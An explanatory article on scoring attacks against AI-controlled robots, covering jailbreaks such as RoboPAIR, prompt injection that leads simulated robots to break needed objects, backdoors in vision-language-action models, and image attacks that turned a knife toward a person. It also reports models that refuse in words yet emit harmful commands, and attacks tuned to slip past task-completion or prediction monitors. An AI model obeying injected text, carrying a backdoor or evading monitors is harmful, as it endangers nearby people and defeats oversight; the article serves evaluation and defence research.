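# How attacks on robots are scored: success, stealth and cost

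## Robots, attacks and the three things measured

Many robots now run on large AI models that accept ordinary language and camera images. This makes the robots easier to instruct, but it also gives outsiders more ways to interfere, because a sentence, a printed sign or a slightly changed picture can alter a robot's physical actions. Researchers attack robots, mostly in simulation, to find such weaknesses. Their results concern three properties of an attack. *Efficacy* is how often the attack works. It is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that meet a stated success criterion. *Stealth* is how hard the attack is for a named observer, human or software, to notice. *Attack cost* is the access, knowledge, equipment, computation, time and attempts that the attack needs.

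The running example is a robot arm at a table with a cup and a plate. Its user asks it to put the cup on the plate.

### The control loop

A robot's *policy* is the program, usually a trained model, that turns sensor readings and instructions into actions. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the path from instruction to physical result as a chain:

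(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

Here u is the user's task, mₜ is any history or stored memory, and oₜ is the raw camera images and other readings at time t. The system uses these to form a description of the scene, sₜ (cup on the left, plate on the right, gripper empty). It reasons about the scene (hₜ), chooses a plan pₜ (grasp, lift, move, release) and produces an action aₜ that the hardware can run. The action changes the state of the arm to rₜ₊₁ and then the surroundings to xₜ₊₁ (the cup is now in the gripper). The next camera image shows the changed table, and the cycle starts again. The robot therefore operates in a *closed loop*, where each action changes what it senses next, so an error can grow or the robot can correct it.

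Designs differ in how many of these steps an outsider can inspect. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four components in robots that use a language model for planning. The language model breaks the request into steps. A translation module turns each step into an executable command, often a call to a fixed skill such as "pick up" or "place". The hardware carries out the command, and a feedback loop reports the outcome so the planner can retry a failed grasp. Anyone with access to the system can read the plan before the arm moves.

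A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements directly, without necessarily producing a readable plan. Kadam and Parsa (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that most recent VLAs for handling objects output a "chunk" of future movements at once, partly because large models compute only a few times a second while motors need commands much more often. Chunking also makes the robot slower to react. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, the robot takes 20 steps a second, so a model that executes fifty movements between observations acts for 2.5 seconds on an old image and will miss a cup that somebody nudges in that time.

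The two designs have begun to mix. Kadam and Parsa describe systems in which one model assigns subtasks to another that moves the arm, and *world-action models*, which predict future observations as well as actions. General-purpose models such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (November 2026) now also control arms by writing code. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a VLA-based competition entry that assigns 14 simulated household tasks to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

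### Where attacks enter

Most attacks belong to one of four families.

- **Manipulated instructions.** The attacker words a request so that a language model ignores its safety training (a *jailbreak*), or hides orders in text that the robot reads during its work (*prompt injection*).
- **Altered scenes or images.** The attacker puts a sign or a patterned patch in the camera's view, or changes the pixels on their way to the model.
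- **False sensor signals.** The attacker feeds a sensor a false physical signal. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI*, cite a civilian drone that an attacker hijacked with false GPS signals.
- **Backdoors.** The attacker corrupts the training data or the model before anyone deploys the robot. The robot then behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears.

The families of attack overlap slightly. A sign and a patch may both be pieces of paper next to the plate, but Liu and colleagues put them in different classes. The robot reads the sign correctly but wrongly treats its text as a command. The patch corrupts the image, so a defence that checks who may give orders does not stop it.

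The same survey sorts 58 attack records, collected up to 15 August 2026, by the parts of the robot each one involves.

| Part of the robot | Attack records |
|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 |
| Action, code and skill interfaces | 29 |
| Task planning and goals | 17 |
| Training data, models and supply chain | 16 |
| User instructions | 15 |
| Internal reasoning | 12 |
| Signs, labels and other meaningful objects in the scene | 10 |
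| Middleware, networks and outside services | 6 |
| Execution control and availability | 5 |
| World state and localisation | 4 |
| Communication between robots | 4 |
| Context and stored memory | 2 |

These figures sum to 149, about 2.6 parts per record, because one paper can count under several headings. RoboPAIR, an automated search for jailbreaks of robots that run on language models, counts under user instructions, planning and action interfaces, although the attacker controls only the instructions. The table therefore shows which parts the research covers, but not where attackers first get in.

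The number of papers on a type of attack doesn't show how dangerous it is. Liu and colleagues caution that paper counts measure academic attention, not the probability of an attack. They say sensors and actions lead the count partly because VLAs are popular and numerical benchmarks for images and movements are relatively easy to build. Stored memory has only two records, but a robot that saves a malicious note as "experience" may retrieve it in many later tasks.

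### What the attacker knows and can touch

A *threat model* states what the attacker wants, knows, can touch and can spend. Researchers usually divide the knowledge part into three levels of access, which Huang and colleagues define as follows. A *white-box* attacker knows everything, including the model's internal weights and the robot's full command interface. A *grey-box* attacker knows some of this, such as which language model does the planning and which commands it can call, but has no access to the motor controllers or hardware safety filters. A *black-box* attacker has no inside knowledge and can only send inputs, such as spoken or written commands. White-box tests are the best at finding the worst case, but they least resemble what a real outsider could do. Black-box attacks are more practical but often weaker, since they rely on trial and error.

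Papers do not use these labels uniformly. In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) attack world-action models and call their setting black-box because the attacker never sees the weights. Their attacker can, however, intercept the camera image, query the model repeatedly and replace the image before it reaches the policy. This is far more access than the voice or text channel in Huang and colleagues' definition. In the cup example, the attacker would control the connection between the arm's camera and its computer instead of only talking to the arm.

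### Efficacy, stealth and cost in the cup example

An *episode* is one run of the robot on one task, from a fixed start to success, failure or time-out. Attacks are scored over episodes, and the baseline is the *clean success rate*, the share of attack-free episodes in which the robot completes its task.

The baseline is less solid than it sounds. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, write it as

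S(m, c) = E[Y | m, c]

where Y is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails, m is the model and c stands for the test conditions. The average runs over starting positions and chance variation. Two VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5, both scored about 98% from the standard starting positions of one LIBERO task group. Ide and colleagues then moved the target object by 4 to 12 centimetres, to places where a third model usually succeeded. X-VLA fell to 22.1% and π0.5 only to 89.5%. No attacker was involved. A clean success rate for the cup task thus means little without a note of where the cup stood.

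Suppose the arm has a high clean success rate, and an attacker makes it miss the plate by altering its camera images. The examples below use invented figures and change one property at a time.

| Attack on the cup task | Failed episodes out of 100 | Episodes in which a bystander notices | Queries to the model per altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 50 | 20 | 16 |
| Same attack on a different model | 30 | 20 | 16 |
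| Arm misses the plate by less | 50 | 5 | 16 |
| Attacker searches less efficiently | 50 | 20 | 32 |

Li and colleagues' measurements on LIBERO come close to this pattern. They attacked three models with the same limit on the change to each pixel (roughly 8 of 255 brightness levels) and the same 16 perturbation queries for each new chunk of movements, but the attack was more effective on some models than on others. It cut task success from 96.5% to 43.1% on one model, from 98.1% to 61.5% on another, and from 98.4% to 66.1% on the third.

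Stealth here means avoiding detection by a software observer that inspects the future a world-action model predicts. A variant of the attack tries to leave that prediction undisturbed. It was almost as effective as the original attack, with the robot's task success at 63.0% instead of 61.5% on one model. It reduced the average disturbance by 7%, from 14.01 to 13.04 on the paper's distance scale, but a smaller distance does not by itself establish that a monitor would miss the attack. The query budget stayed the same, but the cost was not quite constant because this attacker must also be able to see the model's predictions.

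Of the three measures, cost came closest to changing independently of the others. Doubling the queries from 16 to 32 nearly doubled the computing time, to about 29 and 31 seconds per chunk on the two models tested, but lowered task success by only 2.7 and 1.1 points. The prototype also spends time collecting statistics, so a faster version is likely possible. Still, a delay of half a minute for each altered image is workable in a simulator but too long for a physical robot in the middle of a task.

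### Why a robot's score differs from a chatbot's

A tester can score an attack on a chatbot by reading the reply. For an attack on a robot to succeed, the malicious request must also become a plan, then a command the hardware can execute, then a physical result, and the attack can fail at any stage. Harm also depends on the surroundings. Huang and colleagues give the example of a command to move forward, which is safe in an open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person.

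Chat results don't reliably predict even whether a model will refuse when it controls a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models harmful requests, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, first as text and then with control of a simulated two-armed robot. Refusals fell from 73% in text to between 18% and 25% with robot control, depending on the interface. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but never refused on the physical robot. The models often failed to recognise the object, but that can't fully explain the drop, because telling them what the objects were did not restore the refusals.

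Errors also accumulate. In a simple model from *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), each error takes the robot further from the situations in its training data and so raises its chance of another. If the error rate starts at 10% per step and rises by 10 percentage points with every error, the robot makes its ninth error after about 28 steps on average, and from then on it errs at every step. At a constant 10%, nine errors would take 90 steps on average. The model leaves out recovery, which a closed loop also allows, so it describes the bad case. Li and colleagues saw something similar in their simulations. An attacked arm began plausibly, and the attack would have looked harmless if judged on that first movement alone, but the arm then drifted, knocked over nearby objects and failed to grasp the second item it needed.

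Some damage limits how much of its task a robot can still complete. In the simulated attacks of *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), one kind of injected instruction led the robot to break things it needed for its real task. The robot returned to that task every time, but by then it should have been unable to complete it fully. The simulator hid part of this effect by letting the robot slice an egg that was already broken, so the robot scored 0.90 on a task where consistent physics would have limited it to 0.75. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that short simulated episodes can hide irreversible outcomes, and recommends treating simulated and physical trials as separate evidence.

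Physical trials are harder to repeat than chatbot tests, where a tester can send the same message a thousand times at little expense. Li and colleagues ran no physical trials because their method searches for movements whose consequences nobody can bound in advance. Repetition is possible with enough care and equipment, and Sun and colleagues completed 864 trials on a real robot. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, ran a code-writing agent once on each of five physical tasks, and it reached the harmful outcome in all five. One task ended with water over a computer's memory module. They treat these results as evidence that the failures they found in simulation also happen on hardware, but decline to infer a failure rate from them.

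## What counts as a successful attack

Researchers differ on how far an attack must get to count as a success. Some count it when the model agrees to a harmful request, while others require the robot to carry the request out. Both groups usually report an "attack success rate", so 90% may refer to different events in different papers.

### From instruction to outcome

Suppose an attacker wants the arm to drop the cup on the floor and has slipped an instruction to do so into text that the robot reads. Liu and colleagues divide what happens next into four stages.

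| Stage | What must happen | How the attack can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The model takes on the attacker's goal | The model refuses or ignores the instruction |
| Plan | The plan becomes: grasp the cup, move it past the table's edge, release | The model agrees but still plans to use the plate |
| Executable action | The plan becomes commands that the arm can run | The plan calls for a skill that the arm lacks |
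| Physical outcome | The cup lands on the floor | The cup slips from the gripper and stays on the table |

Acceptance is the easiest stage to measure, since a tester needs only the model's response. *RoboJailBench* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks against robots, reports the share of adversarial goals that a model rejects and the share of benign goals that it accepts, and combines them in a harmonic mean. In one test, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview rejected 65% of the adversarial goals and accepted every benign one, for a score of 2 × 65 × 100 / (65 + 100), or about 78.8. A model that refused everything would score zero, although no attack could succeed against it.

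A model's reply is weak evidence about the later stages. Huang and colleagues describe jailbreaks in which the model refuses in words but still generates the harmful commands. A tester who read only the reply would record a failed attack even as the robot began to carry out those commands. A model can also start a task and refuse partway through. In the physical trials by Sun and colleagues, 12 of the 214 refusals came after the task had begun, typically once a wrist camera had shown the object up close.

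Many attacks fail because the harmful plan never becomes an action the robot can execute. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, cites a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues in which many jailbreaks produced robot programs that looked harmful but did nothing harmful. Some called functions that did not exist, some contained logical errors, and some included movements that the robot's joints could not make. Even a valid command may not run, because a system such as ROSClaw, described in the same survey, checks each proposed action against set limits before the robot executes it.

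### Planning-stage and execution-stage rates

Liu and colleagues recommend reporting the stages separately and give formulas for two of them:

P-ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[pᵢ meets G]

E-ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[xᵢ meets G]

N is the number of test tasks, pᵢ is the robot's plan in task i, xᵢ is the final state of the surroundings, and G is the attacker's goal. 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. P-ASR is the success rate at the planning stage, and E-ASR is the success rate at the execution stage.

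Suppose the attacker tries the cup attack in 100 episodes. The robot plans to drop the cup on the floor in 80 of them, and the cup ends up there in 30, so P-ASR is 80% and E-ASR is 30%. The gap is 50 percentage points, and the ratio is 30/80, or 0.375.

That ratio, 37.5%, may not be the share of malicious plans that worked. If 6 of the 30 cups fell by accident in episodes where the robot had planned to use the plate, only 24 of the 80 malicious plans worked, which is 30%. To calculate this share, a tester needs the plan and outcome of each episode, not just the totals. E-ASR also measures only the final state. If the arm drops the cup and then picks it up again, the episode counts as a failed attack unless the goal is worded to include events before the final state.

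A VLA may produce no readable plan, in which case P-ASR is undefined. Testers can use physical milestones instead. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for backdoors in VLAs. The attacker's goal was to make the robot place a cup on a plate when the user had asked for something else. The researchers followed 500 simulated episodes per attack through five milestones: approaching the cup, grasping it, lifting it, releasing it and leaving it stably on the plate.

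The researchers compared three attacks on one model, OpenVLA-OFT. All three got the arm to approach the cup in nearly every episode, so they would have looked about equally good if only the approach had been counted. The share of episodes still on course then fell by 49.8 percentage points between lifting and release for GoBA, an older attack, and by 45.0 points between release and stable placement for BackdoorVLA-VT. The researchers' own attack still had 90.2% of episodes on course at release and 86.4% at the end, compared with final rates of 14.8% for BackdoorVLA-VT and 7.6% for GoBA.

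### RoboPAIR's three perfect scores

The best-known success rates in this field come from RoboPAIR, an automated search for robot jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) tested it on three systems, with seven harmful actions per system and five trials per action. RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials on each system, but the criterion for success differed between systems.

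| System | Attacker's access | What counted as success | Direct requests | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a driving model | White-box | A written plan that would be dangerous if a vehicle followed it | 5/35 | 9/35 | 35/35 |
| Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | Grey-box | The robot executed actions that served the harmful goal | 1/35 | 5/35 | 35/35 |
| Go2, a commercial robot dog | Black-box | The requested action physically took place | 3/35 | 17/35 | 35/35 |

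The Dolphins result measures success at the planning stage. No vehicle had to move, and the test could not show whether a car's controls would have accepted the plan. The Go2 result measures success at the physical stage, but the action could be as simple as walking forward and sitting down, so the result is little evidence of how serious the outcome was. Adding the three rows to get "105 out of 105" would mix these different events.

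The results for PAIR, an earlier method for jailbreaking chatbots, show how much the executable-action stage matters. On the Jackal, PAIR succeeded in only 5 of 35 trials, partly because its prompts led the planner to misuse the robot's commands. RoboPAIR adds a check that the commands exist on the target robot. Each trial could include up to ten rounds of automated search for a prompt. If no prompt met the search's threshold, the researchers scored the best one found.

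These models date from 2024, and later results are mixed. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, RoboPAIR succeeded 81.11% of the time against Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview on the instructions from *RoboJailBench*. RoboGuard, a defence that checks plans against safety rules, cut this to 31.11%. Another attack, which describes harmful acts in innocuous terms, still succeeded 94.44% of the time with RoboGuard in place. Since *RoboJailBench* scores whether a model rejects a goal, these figures probably show how often the model accepted a goal, not what the robot physically did.

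Attackers may not need to jailbreak more recent models at all. Sun and colleagues had six models control a real robot by commanding gripper positions. With little or no adversarial prompting, the models refused only 18% of 612 harmful trials. In 2024, direct requests to the three systems nearly always failed. This difference doesn't show that robots have become more compliant, because the requests differed. RoboPAIR's were openly harmful, while four of the five used by Sun and colleagues sounded mundane, and the danger was apparent only to someone who recognised the objects. The fifth, to stab a doll, was openly violent, and the models refused it in 70 of 118 trials. Sun and colleagues also counted refusals rather than completed tasks, so a model that accepted a task and then fumbled it still counted as compliant.

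### Untargeted, static and targeted success

Even at the physical stage, attackers can want different things. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a framework for comparing attacks on VLAs, uses three measures.

- **Untargeted success** means that the robot fails its task. The rate is 1 − SR, where SR is the robot's task success rate under attack.
- **Static success** means that the robot stops responding. The rate is the share of trials in which the arm stays still throughout.
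- **Targeted success** means that the robot does the specific thing the attacker chose. The rate is the share of trials in which it carries out that sequence of actions.

In the cup example, an untargeted attack succeeds if the arm misses the plate, knocks the cup over, picks up the wrong object or never moves. Because the arm can fail in so many ways, an attacker can reach a 100% success rate without controlling what it does, perhaps just by covering the camera. A targeted attacker who wants the cup in the sink must get the arm to find the cup, grasp it, carry it to the sink and let go, with each movement depending on the last. A robot will almost never do this by chance, so a 50% targeted rate can demonstrate more control than a 100% untargeted rate.

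Huang, Chen and colleagues report both measures for the same attacks. On the model OpenVLA, GoBA made the robot fail the user's task in 94.2% of episodes but complete the attacker's task in only 7.7%. In simulation, their own attack scored 98.8% and 75.3% on the same measures. On a real arm, it disrupted 72 of 80 tasks and completed the attacker's task in 46. Completing the attacker's task required the arm to leave the user's objects alone, so those 46 are among the 72 disruptions, and the other 26 disrupted the user's task without completing the attacker's.

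However, the advantage of targeted rates depends on the target. In one of the four real tasks, the arm completed the user's request in 30% of clean trials but the attacker's in 70% of attacked ones. The user had asked for a longer job with an apple, a bowl and a tray, while the attacker just wanted a cup on a plate. An attacker who chose "leave the cup where it is" would have an even easier target, which is close to static success. More control also doesn't always mean more harm, since an arm that flails at random may hit somebody.

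Untargeted rates have a further problem, which is that robots also fail without an attacker. *AttackVLA* acknowledges this, and some researchers build a correction into the formula. *BadVLA* (2025), an untargeted backdoor study, defines ASR as

ASR = min(1, (1 − A/A₀) × B/B₀)

where A and B are the attacked model's task success rates with and without the trigger, and A₀ and B₀ are those of the original model. Take an original model that succeeds 90% of the time in both conditions, and a backdoored copy that succeeds 9% of the time with the trigger and 81% without it. The *BadVLA* formula gives (1 − 0.1) × 0.9, or 81%. The simpler 1 − SR gives 91% for the same episodes. The difference arises partly because *BadVLA* penalises a backdoor that damages normal performance, which is arguably a matter of stealth. Li, Zhao and colleagues later tested the *BadVLA* attack with the simpler formula, so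 published ASRs for this one attack do not all measure the same quantity.

### Attempted and completed steps

In the August 2026 study *When Prompts Control Robots*, injected text led simulated robots to break things they needed. The study divides each of the attacker's two goals into steps and counts attempts and completions separately. One goal has two steps, breaking a mug and breaking an egg. The other has four, ending with a knife inside a closed microwave. The *attempt rate* is the share of steps that the language model tries, and the study's ASR is the share that the simulator confirms as completed.

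For the two-step goal, the two rates differed by only 0.02 on average across five styles of injected instruction. The whole difference came from one style, where the simulator rejected an action because the robot had not met its preconditions. With two robots, the rates were the same. Almost everything the model tried worked, probably largely because the simulator lets a robot break a mug with a single command, without having to control its grip. The researchers also added the malicious text directly to the robot's observations instead of having a camera read it, so they treat their rates as an upper bound.

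They sorted 80 runs with a single robot by what happened to each side's goal.

| | User's task failed | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal achieved | 44 | 10 |
| Attacker's goal not achieved | 20 | 6 |

The attack succeeded in 64 of the 80 runs (80%) by the untargeted definition and in 54 (67.5%) by the attacker's own goal. The untargeted rate misses the 10 runs (12.5%) in which the robot completed both its assigned task and the attacker's. The study describes these runs as especially concerning because a monitor that checks only whether the robot finished its task would not flag them.

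The label "achieved" is generous here, because it must include partial completion. It covers 35 of the 50 runs with the two-step goal (70%), but on average those 50 runs completed 45% of the steps. If all 35 had completed both steps, the average would be at least 70%. The totals imply that only about 10 of the 50 runs completed both steps. A reader could fairly put the success rate at 70%, 45% or 20%.

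With several robots, there is also the question of which one carries out the attack. When the researchers put malicious text only in the first robot's observations, the second robot joined the attack in all five runs, because a single language model call processes both robots' observations and chooses both robots' actions. The attack success rate was 0.80 whichever robot they targeted. But the robots still finished the user's task in three of five runs when the first robot was targeted, and in none when the second was.

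### Testing a component or the whole system

Attacks on self-driving cars can also be tested at different levels. A *component-level* test covers one part of the system, such as the software that detects stop signs, and a *system-level* test covers how the whole vehicle drives. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences, which they divided into 63 entries. Component-level tests appeared in 90.5% of the entries and system-level tests in 25.4% (16 of 63), with some entries having both. The other 74.6% had only component-level tests. For camera-based object detection, the most studied component, the system-level share was 7.4%. Comparable reviews found system-level tests in 100% of papers on attacking drones and 94% of papers on attacking speech recognition.

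The 25.4% describes the field around 2021, and no later review seems to have repeated the count. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that research on system-level attacks has grown rapidly, and that most of the attacks target perception and are tested in simulation.

The meaning of "system-level" also varies. In *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving software, it can mean running the complete software on recorded data and comparing its decisions with an expert driver's route. This test is *open-loop*, meaning that the software's decisions don't change the recording. Shen and colleagues reserve "system-level" for closed-loop tests.

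There are good reasons to test a robot's components separately. Component tests are cheap, while Shen and colleagues put the price of a self-driving test vehicle at about $250,000, not counting the test site or the risk of a crash. Even a simulator takes substantial engineering work to adapt. Component tests also make faults easier to locate. If a robot arm's vision model fails to find a cup in an altered image, the tester knows which part to fix, whereas if the arm drops the cup, the fault could lie in its vision, its plan or its grip. System-level results also depend on details such as speed and road layout, so they may not carry over to another vehicle.

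A component can fail without the whole system failing. Shen and colleagues reproduced three attacks that hide stop signs from a car's camera and tested them in simulation at five speeds from 10 to 30 miles per hour, in varied light and weather. In at least some conditions, each attack hid the sign from the detector in all or nearly all of its best 50 consecutive frames. Yet two of the attacks never made the car run the stop sign, and the third did so only at 10 miles per hour.

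The tracking software saved the car because it keeps track of an object for a while after the detector loses it. Suppose the tracker drops a sign only after 50 missed frames in a row, and the attack hides the sign in each frame independently with probability 0.9. The chance of 50 straight misses is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At a probability of 0.98, it is only 36%. Real misses tend to cluster, which makes long runs more likely than this, but Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that even a 98% success rate against a detector may not be enough to affect tracking. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a similar finding by Wang and colleagues that attacks causing more than 70% of objects to be missed or misread could still have no effect on the full driving system.

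Closed-loop operation can also increase an attack's effect, as it did when the arm drifted in the *BadWAM* experiments. Testing only the first movement would have understated that effect, just as testing only the stop-sign detector overstated the danger to the car. These errors vary in size, so a tester cannot correct a component score by a standard amount.

Logging can give closed-loop tests the diagnostic advantage of component tests. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping logs of every run at the model, planning, action and physical levels. With these logs, a closed-loop test can show, for example, both that a cup fell and at which level the attack took effect, although it still costs as much as any other closed-loop test.

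## How serious the physical outcome is

A score based on task completion doesn't measure whether a robot endangered anyone. It counts an attack as successful when the arm freezes with a cup in its gripper, though this is usually harmless. If an arm slicing an apple passes its knife a few centimetres from the user's hand and then finishes the job perfectly, the score doesn't register the danger. Freezing can also be dangerous, because an arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against the table may keep pressing.

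To score danger, a tester needs a physical quantity and a limit. Safety standards for robots that work beside people supply both.

### Distance, speed and contact

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, in 2016. One of its quantities is the *protective separation distance*, the gap a robot needs in order to stop before it reaches a person. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives the formula as

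S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r

Sₕ is how far the person moves before the robot stops. Sᵣ is how far the robot travels before it reacts, and Sₛ is how far it travels while braking. C is a margin for the person's reach, and the two Z terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose an arm moves towards its user at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily for 0.3 seconds, while the user walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. In those 0.4 seconds, the user covers 0.64 m, and the arm covers 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m while braking. Adding 0.10 m for the remaining terms gives a required distance of 0.99 m. If the user stands still, the required distance is only 0.35 m, so it changes from moment to moment.

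*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) notes that ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, limits "reduced speed" to a maximum of 250 mm/s.

When a robot is allowed to touch people, the limits apply to force and pressure. They cover 29 regions of the body and differ for brief impact, from which the body part can recoil, and sustained contact such as clamping. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces the limits largely to a study of when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. Contact that exceeds a limit may therefore hurt but will not necessarily cause injury.

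Zanella and colleagues also derive the highest speed at which a robot can hit someone without exceeding a force limit:

v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

F_max is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body tissue, and m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, meaning the mass of each that takes part in the collision. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) used a limit of 280 newtons and a mass of 5.6 kg for a human arm. With an assumed stiffness of 75,000 N/m, a robot with an effective mass of 5 kg may move at up to 0.63 m/s, and one with an effective mass of 20 kg at up to 0.49 m/s. If the table prevents the person's arm from recoiling, the 1/m_H term disappears and these limits fall to 0.46 and 0.23 m/s. The stricter force limits for sustained contact would at least halve these speeds.

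For a sharp tool such as a knife, a distance limit is more practical than a force limit. The standard force limits assume a contact area of about one square centimetre, and the permitted force shrinks in proportion to the area. A blade that touches a hundredth of that area would have to move at a hundredth of the speed otherwise allowed, or about 6 mm/s for the lighter robot.

### Where ISO/TS 15066 stands now

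In the introduction to Part 2 of ISO 10218, ISO (2025) states that the document incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann and colleagues found the separation-distance formulas in a binding annex, and the contact limits and measurement methods in annexes that give guidance. According to Zanella and colleagues, the contact limits did not change, so a study that cites ISO/TS 15066 from 2016 uses the same limits.

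ISO still lists the 2016 specification as published but due for revision. Work on a successor about biomechanical thresholds began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards institute.

The 2025 edition of the standard drops the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be validated as collaborative. For example, the same arm may be safe with a sponge but unsafe with a knife. The standard covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and whose operators are working adults. A tester can use its limits for a robot in a home kitchen, but meeting them there does not show that the robot complies with the standard or is safe around children.

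### ANNIE's three levels of violation

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, used ideas from ISO/TS 15066 to score attacks that alter a robot's camera images. They wrote three safety rules:

‖xₑ − xₕ‖ > T_critical

vₑ ≤ Tₑ and vₒ ≤ Tₒ

contacts ∩ forbidden objects = ∅

The distance rule requires the end of the arm to stay more than a set distance from the person while the robot holds a dangerous tool. Breaking it is a *critical* violation. The speed rule limits how fast the end of the arm and the objects around it can move. Breaking it is a *dangerous* violation, as is having the gripper in the wrong state, such as letting go of a cup of hot tea too early. The contact rule forbids the robot to touch certain objects. Breaking it is a *risky* violation, a level that assumes nobody is within the robot's immediate reach.

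The rules apply throughout the run, not just to its final state, so a knife that comes too close counts as a violation even if the robot then slices the apple.

The benchmark has nine simulated tabletop scenarios, three per level, and 2,400 sequences of images and actions for training and testing. The researchers attacked two small policies, ACT and Baku, using 20 test sequences per scenario. They had full access to the models and altered every image.

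| Level | Scenarios | Baku | ACT | Average of task results | Average in the paper's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Cut an apple with a knife, open canned food, open a box with scissors | 83% | 60% | 72% | 52% |
| Dangerous | Put a cup on a plate, a fork near a plate, an apple on a plate | 60% | 43% | 52% | 67% |
| Risky | Put a sponge in the sink, pour wine, take coffee | 53% | 47% | 50% | 50% |

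The last two columns should agree but don't. The dangerous level looks easiest to attack in the summary figures of 52%, 67% and 50%, but the critical level looks easiest in the results for individual tasks. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Both sets of figures support its broader finding that the attacks broke safety rules in at least half of the tests at each level.

Success rates also varied widely around these averages. At the dangerous level, the attack on Baku succeeded in 10% of tests with the cup and 100% with the fork. The researchers trained a separate attack model for each scenario and report that their method performs poorly on tasks it was not trained on, so these rates do not predict how well it would work on a new task.

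The safety rules in *ANNIE* follow ISO/TS 15066 less closely than they appear to. The standard's separation distance varies with the speeds of the robot and the person, but *ANNIE* uses a fixed threshold. The standard also limits how hard a robot may press on a human body, while the contact rule in *ANNIE* covers objects and ignores force. A violation in the benchmark is evidence of unsafe behaviour, but it may not be a breach of the standard.

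### What the knife test showed

Huang, Wang and colleagues also tested their attack on hardware. They trained ACT on real-world data for cutting an apple, applied the attack to recorded sequences of images and actions, and replayed the attacked sequences on a UR3 robot arm. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned the knife towards a nearby person and approached them.

In a replay, the robot follows movements fixed in advance, regardless of what its camera sees during the run. The test therefore shows that a real arm can perform the attacked movements and that they can bring a knife towards someone. This is useful because a simulator may allow movements that a real arm's joints or motors cannot make.

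The 40% success rate doesn't show that the attack would work in a closed loop. In a live attack, the attacker would have to alter each new camera image in time. The policy might steer the knife back to the apple, or the arm might drift further off course, as it did in the *BadWAM* experiments. The live success rate could therefore be higher or lower.

### Comparing violations and task failures

Huang, Wang and colleagues say that attacks should be compared only with others at the same severity level. For example, an attack that makes the arm knock over a sponge holder in every test isn't twice as bad as one that brings a knife too close to a person in half of them. Within a level, they favour attacks with higher success rates and smoother, more normal-looking motion. They also report an average success rate of 56% across all three levels, which is not fully consistent with their own advice.

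Severity varies even within a level. The "dangerous" level covers both moving hot tea too fast near a person and releasing a fork too early. The levels rank types of hazard, not the resulting harm, so a "critical" violation may cause less harm than a "dangerous" one.

The researchers report the change in task success only as a secondary measure, because an attack can break a safety rule without disrupting the task, or vice versa. For example, ranking two of their attacks by task failure would put the less dangerous one first. The attack on ACT in the cup task changed task success by 100%, presumably reducing it to zero, but broke the speed or gripper rule in only 20% of tests. The attack on Baku in the apple-and-plate task changed task success by only 20% but broke the rule in 70% of tests.

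Causing danger also seems to take more control than causing failure. The attack succeeded 10% of the time when it pushed the policy's actions in random directions, 30% when it always pushed them towards the person, and 50% when the trained attack model chose the direction.

### Thresholds and graded measures

All three *ANNIE* rules give a yes-or-no answer, which makes them easy to automate and turn into a success rate. But a threshold doesn't show how badly the robot broke the rule. With a limit of 0.20 m, a knife that comes within 0.19 m of a person counts the same as one that touches them, while a knife at 0.21 m counts as safe.

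This can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In the invented example below, each attack has five episodes.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Closest approach in each episode (m) | 0.17, 0.18, 0.19, 0.19, 0.30 | 0, 0, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 |
| Violations with a 0.20 m limit | 80% | 40% |
| Violations with a 0.15 m limit | 0% | 40% |

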